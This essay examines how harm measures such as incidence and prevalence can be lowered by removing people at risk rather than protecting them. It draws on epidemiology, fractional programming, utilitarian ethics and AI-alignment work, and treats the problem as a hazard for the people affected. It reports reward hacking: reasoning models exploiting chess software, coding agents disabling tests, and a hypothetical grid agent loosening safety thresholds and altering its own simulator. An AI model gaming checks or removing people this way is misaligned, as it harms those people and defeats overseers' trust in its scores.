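# Harm objectives that can be met by removing the people at risk

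## Harm rates and the people they are counted over

Many objectives in medicine, public policy and artificial intelligence (AI) are to make some harm rarer. A health service might aim, for example, for as few people as possible to have cancer, and judge its progress by the number of cases in its cancer register. That number can fall because doctors prevent or cure the disease, which is all the health service had in mind. It can also fall because someone kills the patients or the people about to become patients, because officials keep people out of the register, or because clinics stop testing and tumours grow unrecorded.

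This matters most when a person or process is looking for ways to lower the number, as managers do when their pay depends on a target and AI systems do when training rewards them for a score.

### The parts of a harm measure

A harm measure is the formula that turns recorded harms into the number someone wants to lower. It may be a count, a probability, a proportion or a rate. Most are fractions. The numerator is the number of recorded harms, and the denominator is the number of people among whom they are counted or, in some measures, the total time those people spent at risk.

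The population at risk consists of the people who could still suffer the measured harm and whose harm would be counted. (In AI testing, the members may be test items, such as questions that a model might answer dangerously.) The epidemiologist Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, illustrates both conditions with five imaginary people whom researchers follow to measure deaths from leukaemia. One dies of leukaemia and is counted in the numerator. One dies in a car crash and leaves the population at risk because that person can no longer die of leukaemia. One loses touch with the researchers and may well die of leukaemia later, but leaves the population at risk because the researchers would not know to count the death. The other two are followed to the end.

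An optimizer is any process that searches for actions that lower the measure, such as a learning algorithm, a planner, an AI agent, or an institution under incentives. It need not be malicious or understand what the measure represents. Removal is any way of lowering the measure by taking people out of the population at risk instead of protecting them. A good vaccine also leaves people unable to catch the disease, but it isn't removal because it protects them and they remain alive and well. However, an immune person and a dead person both add zero to the numerator, so they count the same unless the formula includes another term.

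Removal comes in three kinds:

- Killing ends a life by some other route before the measured harm arrives. A man who would have developed bowel cancer at seventy dies of poison at sixty, and the cancer figures never include him. Statisticians would class his death as a competing event, meaning one after which the measured harm can no longer happen.
- Exclusion takes place before counting starts, so that the person never enters the denominator. A surgeon whose hospital publishes death rates turns away the frailest patients.
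- Censoring ends the observation of someone already under study before anyone knows whether the harm will occur. A clinic stops scanning a heavy smoker in the third year of a five-year study. (Censoring is often innocent. It becomes informative censoring when it is more or less likely for people who are about to suffer the harm.)

### Where the worry comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, describes an AI that does what its makers ask, but the request "turns out to be most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways". In one of Bostrom's cases, retold by John Danaher in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, programmers ask an AI to make people smile, and it could do so by paralysing everyone's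 facial muscles into a permanent smile. A machine may not rule out such solutions, as people do without noticing.

Grace points out that the idea is as old as genies and King Midas. Muehlhauser (2012) finds it applied to machines in Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), whose robots have orders to "guard men from harm". They carry out the order by interfering with every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists. The robots satisfy a harm objective, but they keep people alive and under guard rather than removing them. The AI that freezes faces does not remove people either, since it needs their faces. Removal is narrower than perverse instantiation because it requires an objective whose number improves when there are fewer people to count.

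Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives a clear early example of an objective that can be met by removing the people at risk. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, presents the FAQ as a loose adaptation of Bostrom's book. He imagines a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, whose only goal is to cure cancer. The superintelligence compares plans by how little cancer they leave, how soon they work and how likely they are to succeed. Medicines do moderately well on each measure. Launching the world's nuclear missiles and killing everyone does better on all three, because it is almost certain to work and would leave no cancer almost at once.

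Alexander grants that such a clever machine would know nobody wanted this, but argues that the knowledge would not change its behavior, because its goal includes nothing about what people want. Humans, similarly, know that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. Alexander also considers adding a rule against killing. The machine would still rank the missiles first, so it would look for gaps in the rule. It might delete the rule from its own code or build a copy of itself without it. A stricter rule against causing any death might also forbid the real cure, since if a cure saves a million people, one of them will presumably go on to commit murder. This is a good argument against adding a prohibition to a bad objective. It has much less bearing on whether a better harm measure could keep killing from ranking first.

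Other writers tell the story with different victims and timing. In Wiblin's 2017 profile of AI risk for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a drug company gives its algorithms the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". HealthKnowledge's *Measures of disease frequency and disease burden*, a public-health teaching text, defines incidence as the number of new cases that develop in a population at risk during a set period. The algorithms design a compound that prevents cancer, so everybody takes it, but the compound also carries a molecular clock. Years later the clock releases a toxin that kills people before they are old enough to develop the disease. Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, a charity's introduction to the subject, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with a version in which the medicine kills tumour and patient together. Those deaths reduce the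 number of people living with cancer but not its incidence, because the patients were already cases.

It is unclear who first told the story about curing cancer by killing everyone, and it may be folklore. A commenter under *Using computers to find a cure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says variations on it come up "quite often".

The programmer Jeff Kaufman, in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), quoted the 80,000 Hours version of the story along with several others and found them all "kind of silly", because each prompts the listener to ask why nobody would just do the obvious sensible thing. Wiblin had conceded in the profile that the worry was about similar unintended consequences, not this particular drug. *Using computers to find a cure* makes a more technical objection. A programmer can't just type "cure cancer" into an optimization program, but has to build a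 model, probably a crude one of the chemistry inside cells, and then define what makes a solution good. The score might be the fraction of cancer cells that a chemical disrupts, multiplied by the fraction of healthy cells that it leaves alone. A poison that destroys every cell would score zero because it leaves no healthy cells alone, and the program couldn't propose using missiles because the model doesn't include them.

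That seems right, though incomplete, and it separates two conditions that the popular versions treat as one. The formula has to reward removal, and the optimizer has to be able to find and carry out a way of removing people. The cell model meets neither condition. An AI agent instructed to lower a hospital's recorded cancer rate, with access to its appointment system, might meet both without superhuman powers, since cancelling scans is clerical work. Killing gets most of the attention in this literature, but exclusion and censoring are far easier to carry out.

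Real machines have also exploited loosely written objectives. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. The group, at the AI company DeepMind, had by then collected around 60 examples. Krakovna's earlier announcement of the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the term to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. In one case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a program steering a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in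 circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

These cases answer part of Kaufman's complaint, since they are real and involved no superintelligence. They are weaker evidence about removing people, because the height of a block is not a count over people who can die or go missing. Krakovna and colleagues also note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, and this applies to harm measures too. A harm measure can therefore work well for years and fail when a better optimizer is used.

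### Falsification, dilution and displacement

Some other ways to lower a harm figure look like removal but call for different remedies. Suppose a register enrols 1,000 people without cancer and, five years later, reports the share of those enrolled who have developed it. Without any intervention, 50 of them would develop cancer. Each action in the table roughly halves the reported share.

| Action | Recorded cases | People enrolled | Reported share | What happens in fact |
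|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 develop cancer |
| Prevention: doctors prevent half the cancers | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 develop cancer, 25 stay well |
| Killing: someone kills 25 of the 50 before their tumours appear | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 develop cancer, 25 die of something else |
| Exclusion: the register refuses to enrol 25 of the 50 | 25 | 975 | 2.6% | 50 develop cancer |
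| Censoring: clinics stop testing 25 of the 50 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 50 develop cancer |
| Falsification: clerks enter 25 of the tumours as benign | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 50 develop cancer |
| Dilution: the register enrols 1,000 more people with almost no risk | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5% | 50 develop cancer |
| Displacement: a factory sends its carcinogenic waste to another town | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 develop cancer here, 25 in the other town |

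Falsification puts something untrue on the record, so an auditor who re-examines the tissue samples will catch the clerks. The same auditor could check all 975 entries in the register that excluded people and find every one accurate. To notice the exclusion, the auditor would need a separate list of who should have been in the register. The nearest AI counterpart of falsification is reward tampering, which Krakovna and colleagues treat as a separate problem. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the stored objective or with the score itself, for instance by taking over the computer it runs on and setting its own reward to a high value. Some acts are both falsification and exclusion. A clerk who deletes the row of someone already enrolled removes that person from the count and also makes the register a false record of who was enrolled.

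Dilution adds safe people to the denominator without changing the numerator. All 50 cases remain on record, so a count of cases stays the same. But if the register can hold only 1,000 names, each safe person added displaces someone else, and dilution starts to become exclusion.

Displacement poses a different problem. The reported figure is true and people in the first town are safer, but someone drew the boundary of the count in the wrong place. One way to tell displacement from removal is to ask whether the hazard or the people moved. Shipping the waste to another town displaces the harm. Rehousing the 25 likeliest future patients in a town outside the register's coverage is removal, because their risk is unchanged but the register no longer counts them.

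### Why clinical trials are a place to look for remedies

Medical researchers often deal with the removal of people at risk, and most of it is unplanned. Rothman argues that researchers usually cannot measure the risk of a disease directly over any appreciable period, because some of the people under study will die of other causes first. They can sometimes ignore this, as in the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine, which followed hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren for one year. So few died of other causes that simple proportions were good enough, which is not the case with older patients or longer studies. People also move away or drop out, and Rothman says this creates a similar difficulty. Trials exclude some people deliberately, through entry criteria that commonly rule out those who are too ill or already take some other drug.

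All three kinds of removal occur in ordinary trials, and trial statisticians have had to decide how to handle each. They have rules for who stays in the denominator after leaving the study, and for when to count a death as a bad outcome in itself (a composite endpoint). They use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity a study is designed to measure, including how deaths and dropouts are treated.

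These methods were not designed for an opponent that removes people to improve the figures. In Rothman's example, one of the five people died in a car crash that had no such purpose. Many statistical corrections rest on an assumption about who leaves, often that the people who dropped out resemble those who stayed, after adjusting for factors such as age and health. An optimizer that can choose who leaves has a strong incentive to break that assumption, because it gains most by removing the people who were about to suffer the harm.

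## How different harm measures respond when people are removed

If an optimizer can choose who leaves, its choice will depend on the harm measure it is minimizing. Some measures fall whenever anyone leaves, while others fall only when high-risk people leave and rise when low-risk people do.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people who have not yet suffered the harm, 900 have a 1% chance of suffering it in the coming year and the other 100 have a 20% chance. If nobody intervenes, the expected number of harms is 9 in the larger group and 20 in the smaller one, for a total of 29, or 2.9% of the population.

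### Six measures of one group

Let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ suffers the harm during the year if they stay in the population at risk. $N$ is the number of people at the start, $S$ is the group that remains after any removal, and $|S|$ is its size. We assume for now that removal happens on the first day, just after the register has recorded all $N$ names.

- The expected count adds up the risks of everyone who remains: $\sum_{i \in S} p_i$. The number of harms in any actual year will scatter around it.
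- The probability of at least one harm is $1 - \prod_{i \in S}(1 - p_i)$. The product is the chance that everyone escapes, provided that one person's harm has no bearing on another's.
- Cumulative incidence over the starting group divides the expected count by everyone present at the start, including those since removed: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} p_i$.
- The proportion among those remaining divides by the people who are left: $\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_i$.
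- The person-time rate divides by time instead of heads: $\sum_{i \in S} p_i \,/ \sum_{i \in S} t_i$, where $t_i$ is the time that person $i$ can expect to spend at risk. As EUPATI's *Incidence*, a teaching text on medical research, explains, this denominator combines the number of people with the amount of time. Someone who suffers the harm in June stops adding time in June.
- The hazard is the risk in the next interval of time among people still at risk when the interval begins. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial, contrasts it with the survival probability, which is the chance of getting from the start to a given date without the event.

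In the first year the yearly hazard equals the proportion harmed among those remaining, but after that it falls. About 891 of the low-risk people and 80 of the high-risk people reach the second year unharmed, and the hazard for that year is 2.6%. By the tenth year it is 1.3%. Nobody's own risk has changed. The hazard falls because high-risk people tend to be harmed sooner, and people who have been harmed leave the population at risk. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* traces several problems in comparing treatments to this depletion of susceptible people. An optimizer that removes the 100 high-risk people on the first day immediately brings the hazard to 1.0%, a level the group would otherwise take about twenty years to approach.

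The table gives the first-year figures and adds a treatment that halves everyone's risk. For the person-time column, harms fall evenly through the year, so each person who suffers one spends six months at risk on average.

| Action | Expected count | Chance of at least one harm | Cumulative incidence over the 1,000 | Proportion of those remaining (and first-year hazard) | Harms per 100 person-years |
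|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | over 99.99% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.94 |
| Treat everyone, halving each risk | 14.5 | over 99.99% | 1.45% | 1.45% | 1.46 |
| Remove the 100 high-risk people | 9 | 99.99% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.01 |
| Remove 500 people at random | 14.5 | over 99.99% | 1.45% | 2.9% | 2.94 |
| Remove all but ten low-risk people | 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.01 |
| Remove everyone | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0/0 | 0/0 |

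The treatment is the only option that protects anyone, but it does not rank first in any column. It lowers the number of people harmed exactly as much as losing half the population at random does. Random losses do not change the proportion harmed among those remaining, but removing the 100 high-risk people still lowers it more than the treatment does.

### Counts fall whoever leaves

When person $i$ leaves, the expected count falls by $p_i$ and cumulative incidence falls by $p_i/N$. Because a risk can't be negative, removing someone never raises either figure, and both reach their minimum when nobody is left. In this sense, both measures reward indiscriminate removal, although an optimizer that can remove only a few people will start with those at highest risk because removing them lowers the total most.

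Dividing by a fixed $N$ changes the units but not the ranking of plans. But the denominator stays fixed only if people leave after the register has recorded them. If officials exclude the 100 high-risk people before counting starts, $N$ is 900, and cumulative incidence is 1.0% instead of 0.9%. It then behaves like the proportion among those remaining. The same written definition can therefore reward different removals depending on when they happen.

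Counts also rise when people who would have died stay alive. In *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, Janvin, Young and colleagues (2023) discuss a large American trial in which intensive treatment to lower blood pressure increased the expected number of acute kidney injuries, but fewer patients receiving it died. The extra injuries might have occurred entirely because patients lived longer and had more time to have them. Janvin and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which patients die soon after starting a treatment. That group would have no kidney injuries, so the treatment would appear successful if judged by that count alone.

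The probability of at least one harm also falls with every removal, but it hardly changes until nearly everyone has gone. With all 900 low-risk people present it is still 99.99%, and it does not drop below one half until only 68 of them remain. Each removal lowers it by more than the one before. Going from ten low-risk people to nine takes off about 0.9 percentage points, thousands of times as much as going from 900 to 899. An optimizer that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help would therefore gain almost nothing from its first few removals, while one that compares whole plans would give the best scores to those that remove the most people.

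That pattern depends on the harms being independent. Suppose a reactor has a 1% chance of an accident that would injure everyone living nearby. The chance of at least one injury is 1% whether 900 people live nearby or only one, so removing people lowers it only if everyone is removed.

### Ratios fall when the right people leave

For the proportion among those remaining and the person-time rate, removal changes both the top and the bottom of a fraction. Let $H$ be the expected harms in the current group and $E$ its total exposure, measured in people or in person-years. The person about to leave accounts for $h$ of the harms and $e$ of the exposure. The change in the ratio is

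$$\frac{H-h}{E-e}-\frac{H}{E}=\frac{e}{E-e}\left(\frac{H}{E}-\frac{h}{e}\right).$$

The fraction in front of the bracket is positive as long as somebody remains, so removing a person lowers the ratio exactly when $h/e$, that person's own ratio of harm to exposure, is higher than the group's. In the example, removing one high-risk person lowers the proportion from 2.900% to 2.883%, while removing one low-risk person raises it to 2.902%.

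Prevalence, the share of people who have a disease at a given moment, is the extreme case. Each person either has the disease or does not, so killing any patient lowers prevalence and killing any healthy person raises it.

The bar for removal drops as people leave. Take three people with risks of 1%, 2% and 9%, whose average is 4%. The second person is well below average and, at first, safe from the optimizer. Once the 9% person has gone the average is 1.5%, and the second person is now above it. Removing that person too brings the average down to 1%. To see where this ends, write the ratio as an average of individual ratios, each weighted by that person's share of the exposure:

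$$\frac{H}{E}=\sum_{i \in S}\frac{e_i}{E}\cdot\frac{h_i}{e_i}.$$

A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest member. So if the optimizer may keep any non-empty group, the lowest ratio it can reach is that of the safest person, and keeping anyone with a higher risk raises it. In the 1,000-person example, all 900 low-risk people tie for safest, so the optimizer gains nothing by removing more people after the first 100. But real people rarely have identical risks. If one of the 900 had a lower risk of 0.5%, the best plan by this measure would be to keep that person and remove the other 999.

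Better prediction reduces the number of removals needed. Of the 100 high-risk people, about 80 would have got through the year unharmed, so removing all of them is crude. An optimizer that knew who would be harmed could remove only those people, about 29, and bring every measure in the table to zero with about 971 people still alive. If it were minimizing the person-time rate, it would also have a reason to wait, because someone who dies the day before the harm would have occurred adds nearly all of their time to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. The "while alive" measure that Janvin and colleagues describe, which divides expected events by expected time alive, has the same weakness.

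### Finding the best group to remove

With ratios, whether one removal helps depends on who else has gone, and 1,000 people can form $2^{1000}$ different groups. One might hope that the size of the search would itself be some protection. It isn't, because a standard branch of mathematics called fractional programming deals with just this kind of problem. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) dates its formal beginning to work by Charnes and Cooper in 1962 on ratios of linear functions, which Dinkelbach extended to other ratios in 1967. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *An Accelerated Newton–Dinkelbach Method*, state the version that applies here. Each $x_i$ is 1 or 0, and the task is to minimise

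$$\frac{c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_mx_m}{d_1x_1 + d_2x_2 + \dots + d_mx_m}.$$

Let $x_i = 1$ if person $i$ stays, and let $c_i$ be that person's expected harm and $d_i$ their exposure. The optimizer's problem is then the following.

Dinkelbach's method finds the lowest possible ratio of harms to exposure by repeatedly solving an easier problem, which is to check whether any group has a ratio below a given value $\lambda$. A group's ratio is below $\lambda$ exactly when its harms minus $\lambda$ times its exposure is negative. That difference is a sum over people, so the method can score each person separately as $h_i - \lambda e_i$. It keeps everyone with a negative score, sets $\lambda$ to that group's ratio, and repeats until no group has a lower ratio.

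With $\lambda$ starting at 2.9%, each low-risk person scores $0.01 - 0.029 = -0.019$ and each high-risk person scores $+0.171$. The method keeps the 900 low-risk people, whose ratio is 1.0%. When $\lambda$ is set to 1.0%, every low-risk person scores zero and no group can score lower, so the method stops. *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026) describes the method's convergence as superlinear in general, meaning that each round closes a growing share of the remaining gap.

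Statisticians have recently applied Dinkelbach's method to removing observations from a study. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, looked for the few observations whose removal would most change the result, to check how far a finding depends on a handful of cases. Testing every possible set of ten from 100 observations would take about 200 days at a million sets a second. With Dinkelbach's method, each round only requires scoring each observation and picking the highest.

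They also show why the obvious shortcut, removing the most influential observation, then the next, and so on, can miss the best set. The shortcut does work for a harm ratio when everyone has the same exposure, because the optimizer can just go down the list from the highest risk. It can fail when exposures differ. Imagine a hospital that reports infections per 100 patient-years over four wards and can leave two wards out of the report:

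| Ward | Expected infections | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 |
| C | 10 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 |

The rate for all four wards together is 8.1%. Leaving out ward A alone lowers it to 6.7%, and leaving out B or C alone lowers it to 7.1%, so the shortcut drops A first. It then drops B and ends at 5.0%. But leaving out B and C gives a lower rate, 4.5%, even though ward A, by far the most dangerous, is still in the report. Dinkelbach's method also leaves out A and B at first, with A scoring highest at $\lambda = 8.1\%$. At the new value of 5.0%, B and C score 5 each and A scores 4.5, so the method switches to leaving out B and C. The same pair still scores highest at 4.5%, so the method stops.

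An optimizer may find the same groups without using this mathematics. A learning algorithm, for example, can try many policies and keep the better ones, though this is slower and less certain to find the best group.

Dadush et al. and Konrad and Kuschnig both start by assuming that the denominator stays above zero. A harm ratio violates that assumption when everyone has been removed, because it becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The programmer must then choose a value or a rule for an empty group, perhaps without noticing. If the program rejects any plan that empties the group, removing the last person can't improve the optimizer's score, though it may still remove everybody else. If the program instead reports a harm level for an empty group, removing everyone becomes the worst available plan at 100% and the best at 0%.

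The last of these is easy to choose by accident. A spreadsheet author does so by telling the sheet to show 0 whenever a division fails, and a programmer does so by adding a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant added, an empty group's harm ratio is zero divided by the constant, which is zero, the best possible score. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest adding such a constant for their own problem, where it is reasonable because they fix in advance how many observations to drop.

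### The same arithmetic in ethics

Moral philosophers found this arithmetic in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average happiness rather than their total happiness. Removing a below-average value raises the average, so it seems the theory should approve of killing people who are less happy than average. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) lists seven writers who made this objection, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, and shows that whether the objection succeeds depends on the order of the calculation.

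One way to measure average happiness is to average over the people alive at each moment and then add up the moments. Hurka imagines a world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best anyone manages today is 10. One man has only 900. He lowers the average at every moment he is alive, so maximizing this total would require killing him. If we instead add up the happiness in each life and then average over all the lives in history, killing him lowers the average, because his life still counts but contains less happiness.

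The whole-life version also has a serious problem. If lives so far have contained 100,000 units on average and future lives would contain only 90,000, the theory implies that everyone should stop having children and let humanity die out. Counting whole lives removes the reward for killing people already in the denominator, but it still rewards keeping future people out of it. The reward for killing also returns if we average within each life before averaging across lives. Someone who has had 1,000 units a year and would have only 900 a year from now on would then raise his own average by dying now.

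The whole-life reply does not work for harm measures. It works for happiness because death cuts short something good that the theory adds up. A harm measure adds up only bad things, so death lowers the total by preventing later ones. The table shows that cumulative incidence falls to zero when everyone dies, even though everyone present at the start stays in the denominator.

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, accepts the whole-life reply but notes an exception. If every further moment would make a person's life worse as a whole, an early death raises the average, which Grill finds quite intuitive. Under a harm measure, every life is like this exception, even the happiest, because another year can only add harm.

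Grill's own proposal is to average lifetime well-being over the people who start life in the same period and then add up the averages. Suppose one person lives for 80 years with a lifetime well-being of 90, and another either lives for 80 years with a well-being of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. If each person were counted in every year they were alive, the yearly averages would add up to 5,600 if the second person lived to 80 and 5,730 if they died at 70. The early death would count as an improvement of 130, even though it made one person worse off and nobody better off. Grill avoids this by assigning each life to the period in which it begins, so that people who die early still count fully in the average.

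Even when groups are fixed at birth, people can still be moved between them. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears object in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that, on Grill's view, an outcome can be better even though the same people exist and every one of them is worse off. Suppose the first group contains two people with well-being of 100 and 60, and the second contains one person with 20. The averages are 80 and 20, which add up to 100. If the person at 60 is instead born a little later, in the second group, and everyone loses one unit, the averages become 99 and 39, which add up to 138. A health service that averaged the rates of its districts could lower its average in the same way, by moving people of middling risk from a safe district to a dangerous one, which lowers the rate in both.

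The counterpart of the expected count is negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. Karl Popper had proposed something close to it. In his 1958 reply, *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering, and on this theory the ruler has a duty to use it. The argument also applies to killing one person. Smart wrote that the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually far outweigh the brief misery of a stiletto in the back. In the terms used here, each $p_i$ is positive, so each removal lowers the sum.

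Smart knew that Popper had other principles, against tyranny and in favour of tolerating the tolerant, which a ruler who blew up the world would presumably violate. He replied that the case against tyranny rests on the misery it causes in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the explosion. He thought that even if the principles did not depend on reducing suffering, anyone who took that aim seriously would let it override them. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* that it was uncharitable to read Popper as holding the theory in this bare form. That seems fair to Popper, but the objection still applies to the theory itself.

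One reply is to change what the theory counts. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) replaces suffering with a measure based on people's needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Smart himself suggested counting the enjoyment that the weapon would destroy. With either change, the theory doesn't need a separate rule to stop the ruler from using the weapon.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) defends negative utilitarianism by comparing it with traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. Traditional utilitarianism would also approve of killing everyone if the killer could replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than killing everyone to prevent suffering, because we more readily excuse killing that prevents something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, than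 killing that makes room for somebody happier. Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, has since granted that many of the common objections to it have counterparts that apply to traditional utilitarianism. He offers new objections that he thinks have no such counterparts, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* disputes this.

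The comparison may well show that Smart's objection is a poor reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. But it does not help anyone who has to write a harm objective, because Knutsson does not deny that minimising suffering can favour killing everyone. Knutsson also considers the reply that killing would seldom be the best option in real life, but whether that is true depends on the circumstances and cannot be worked out from the formula for total suffering.

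An optimizer can also get around a fixed population size by replacing people. Suppose the health service requires the register to always contain exactly 1,000 living people, so that the optimizer can't empty it. The optimizer can still kill the 100 high-risk people and enrol 100 low-risk people in their place. The expected count then falls from 29 to 10 and the proportion from 2.9% to 1.0%, while the register still contains 1,000 living people.

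## Whether an optimizer would choose removal

An optimizer may never remove anybody, even if its harm measure would improve if it did. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent control of its appointment system and scores the agent on the share of enrolled patients whose records show cancer within five years. The argument that the agent will cancel heavy smokers' scans, or do something worse, has five premises:

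1. The score depends only on harms recorded among the people at risk.
2. The optimizer's actions can change who is at risk.
3. Nothing else in the objective or its constraints charges for removal, either by worsening the score or by forbidding the act.
4. Removal is cheaper or surer than prevention.
5. The optimizer searches widely enough to find removal, and it pursues the score as written.

The conclusion follows if all five are true, so a sceptic has to reject at least one.

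### Objectives with several terms

Few real objectives consist of a single harm figure, which counts against premises 1 and 3. A hospital that lowers its cancer rate is still judged on its death rate, waiting times and budget, and its staff are still subject to criminal law. AI developers also combine objectives. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose models are trained in several stages, each with its own objective and a penalty for straying too far from the previous stage. Poisoning patients would score terribly on almost all of these criteria, which is a good reason not to expect it from an ordinary system.

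But an extra term helps only if it penalizes the particular kind of removal heavily enough. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of $c$ to the expected count of harms for every person removed. Removing person $i$ now improves the score only if $p_i > c$. In the 1,000-person example, a penalty of 0.1 protects the 900 people with a 1% risk but not the 100 people with a 20% risk. The penalty must also apply to the method of removal. A penalty on deaths applies to poisoned patients but not to cancelled scans, and a penalty on cancelled scans doesn't apply to patients who were never booked.

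The optimizer may also be able to interfere with the extra term. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The simulation tests should catch this, so the agent alters the simulator too. The grid then has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

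### Access and cost

Premise 2 is false of a program that searches for drugs in a model of cell chemistry, since the model contains no people to remove. It can be true of programs that seem just as harmless. Maier and colleagues describe "performativity", in which a model changes the data on which its developers later train or score it. The standard example is a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users do. Similarly, a program might only rank patients for scanning, but if the clinic runs out of appointments before it reaches the bottom of the list, the ranking determines who goes unscanned. If the developers retrain the program every year to lower recorded cancer, the retraining will favour rankings that put future cancer patients last.

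Whether Premise 4 holds depends on the disease. Measles vaccine is cheap and reliable, so an optimizer minimizing measles has little to gain from keeping children off the register. No comparable prevention exists for pancreatic cancer. An optimizer therefore has the most reason to choose removal where prevention is hardest, and those are the problems for which people most want a powerful optimizer. Supervision also affects how hard removal is. Killing patients would bring in the police, who might stop the plan before it had much effect, while a cancelled scan may go unnoticed.

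The argument doesn't need premise 4 in full. How much time or money each option takes matters only if the optimizer doesn't have enough for both. Otherwise, an optimizer that has found an effective treatment still gains by removing people. Treating all 1,000 people lowers the expected count from 29 to 14.5, and then removing the 100 high-risk people lowers it to 4.5.

### Systems that understand the request

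The strongest objections are to premise 5. One is that language models can interpret requests as people intend them. Someone who asks a current model to reduce cancer deaths does not give it a formula, and the model has learned from human writing to recognize that the request does not mean killing the patients. Scott Alexander's answer, that a machine could recognize this and kill them anyway, assumes that the formula is the goal. That assumption may be wrong if developers have trained the model to follow instructions as intended.

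This works well against the missiles and the poison. It is less reassuring when behaviour is selected by score, as in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned more reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that large models which game their rewards learn to look good under evaluation without achieving what the developers wanted, and rarely fail at the task completely. If the reward were based on a harm measure, this gaming would be more likely to involve missed follow-up appointments and convenient entry criteria than killing people.

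Understanding the request does not always prevent blatant cheating either. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told language models to win against a chess program. Two reasoning models from 2025, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win after inferring that they could not win legally. It is hard to believe that they misunderstood what winning at chess means. Coding agents have similarly stopped tests from running instead of fixing the code.

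### Systems that do not pursue their training objective

The other objection to premise 5 is that training may not produce a system that pursues the score at all. Maier and colleagues call the belief that it does the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argue that it is almost surely false. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the objective that training is meant to minimize, $\hat f$ the trained model, and $f^*$ the best possible model. The gap between them has three parts:

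$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f)-\mathcal{L}(f^*)=\text{optimization error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{approximation error}.$$

Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will be used in. Approximation error arises because a network of finite size cannot represent every function. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none of them is zero.

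This refutes the assumption as Maier and colleagues define it, but they define it as requiring perfection, and a system can fall short of the best possible score while still pursuing it very effectively. Estimation error matters most for removal, because it can change what the system learns to do. In one of their examples, a vision model learns to associate insects with foliage and then fails to recognise them against an unusual background. A hospital agent could go wrong in a similar way if it trained in a simulator where it could not cancel scans, so that only prevention improved its score. It might learn to prevent cancer or to reduce the number of cancer entries in the records. Its behaviour in the simulator would look the same either way, and the difference would appear only when the agent got access to the appointment system.

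Maier and colleagues do not think the gap makes AI safe. They combine it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Let $M$ be the training score (higher is better), $G$ the developer's real goal, and $\xi = M - G$ the discrepancy. They rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about what happens to $G$ when developers keep only models with higher and higher $M$. If extreme values of $G$ are more common than extreme values of $\xi$, further selection keeps helping. If extreme values of $\xi$ are more common, models with large discrepancies come to dominate the top scores, and $G$ can fall as $M$ rises.

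The theorems cover only certain families of probability distributions, and nobody knows which case applies to a real AI system. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the discrepancy can grow in many directions that the training score does not constrain. They want a limit on how strongly developers optimize, since nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

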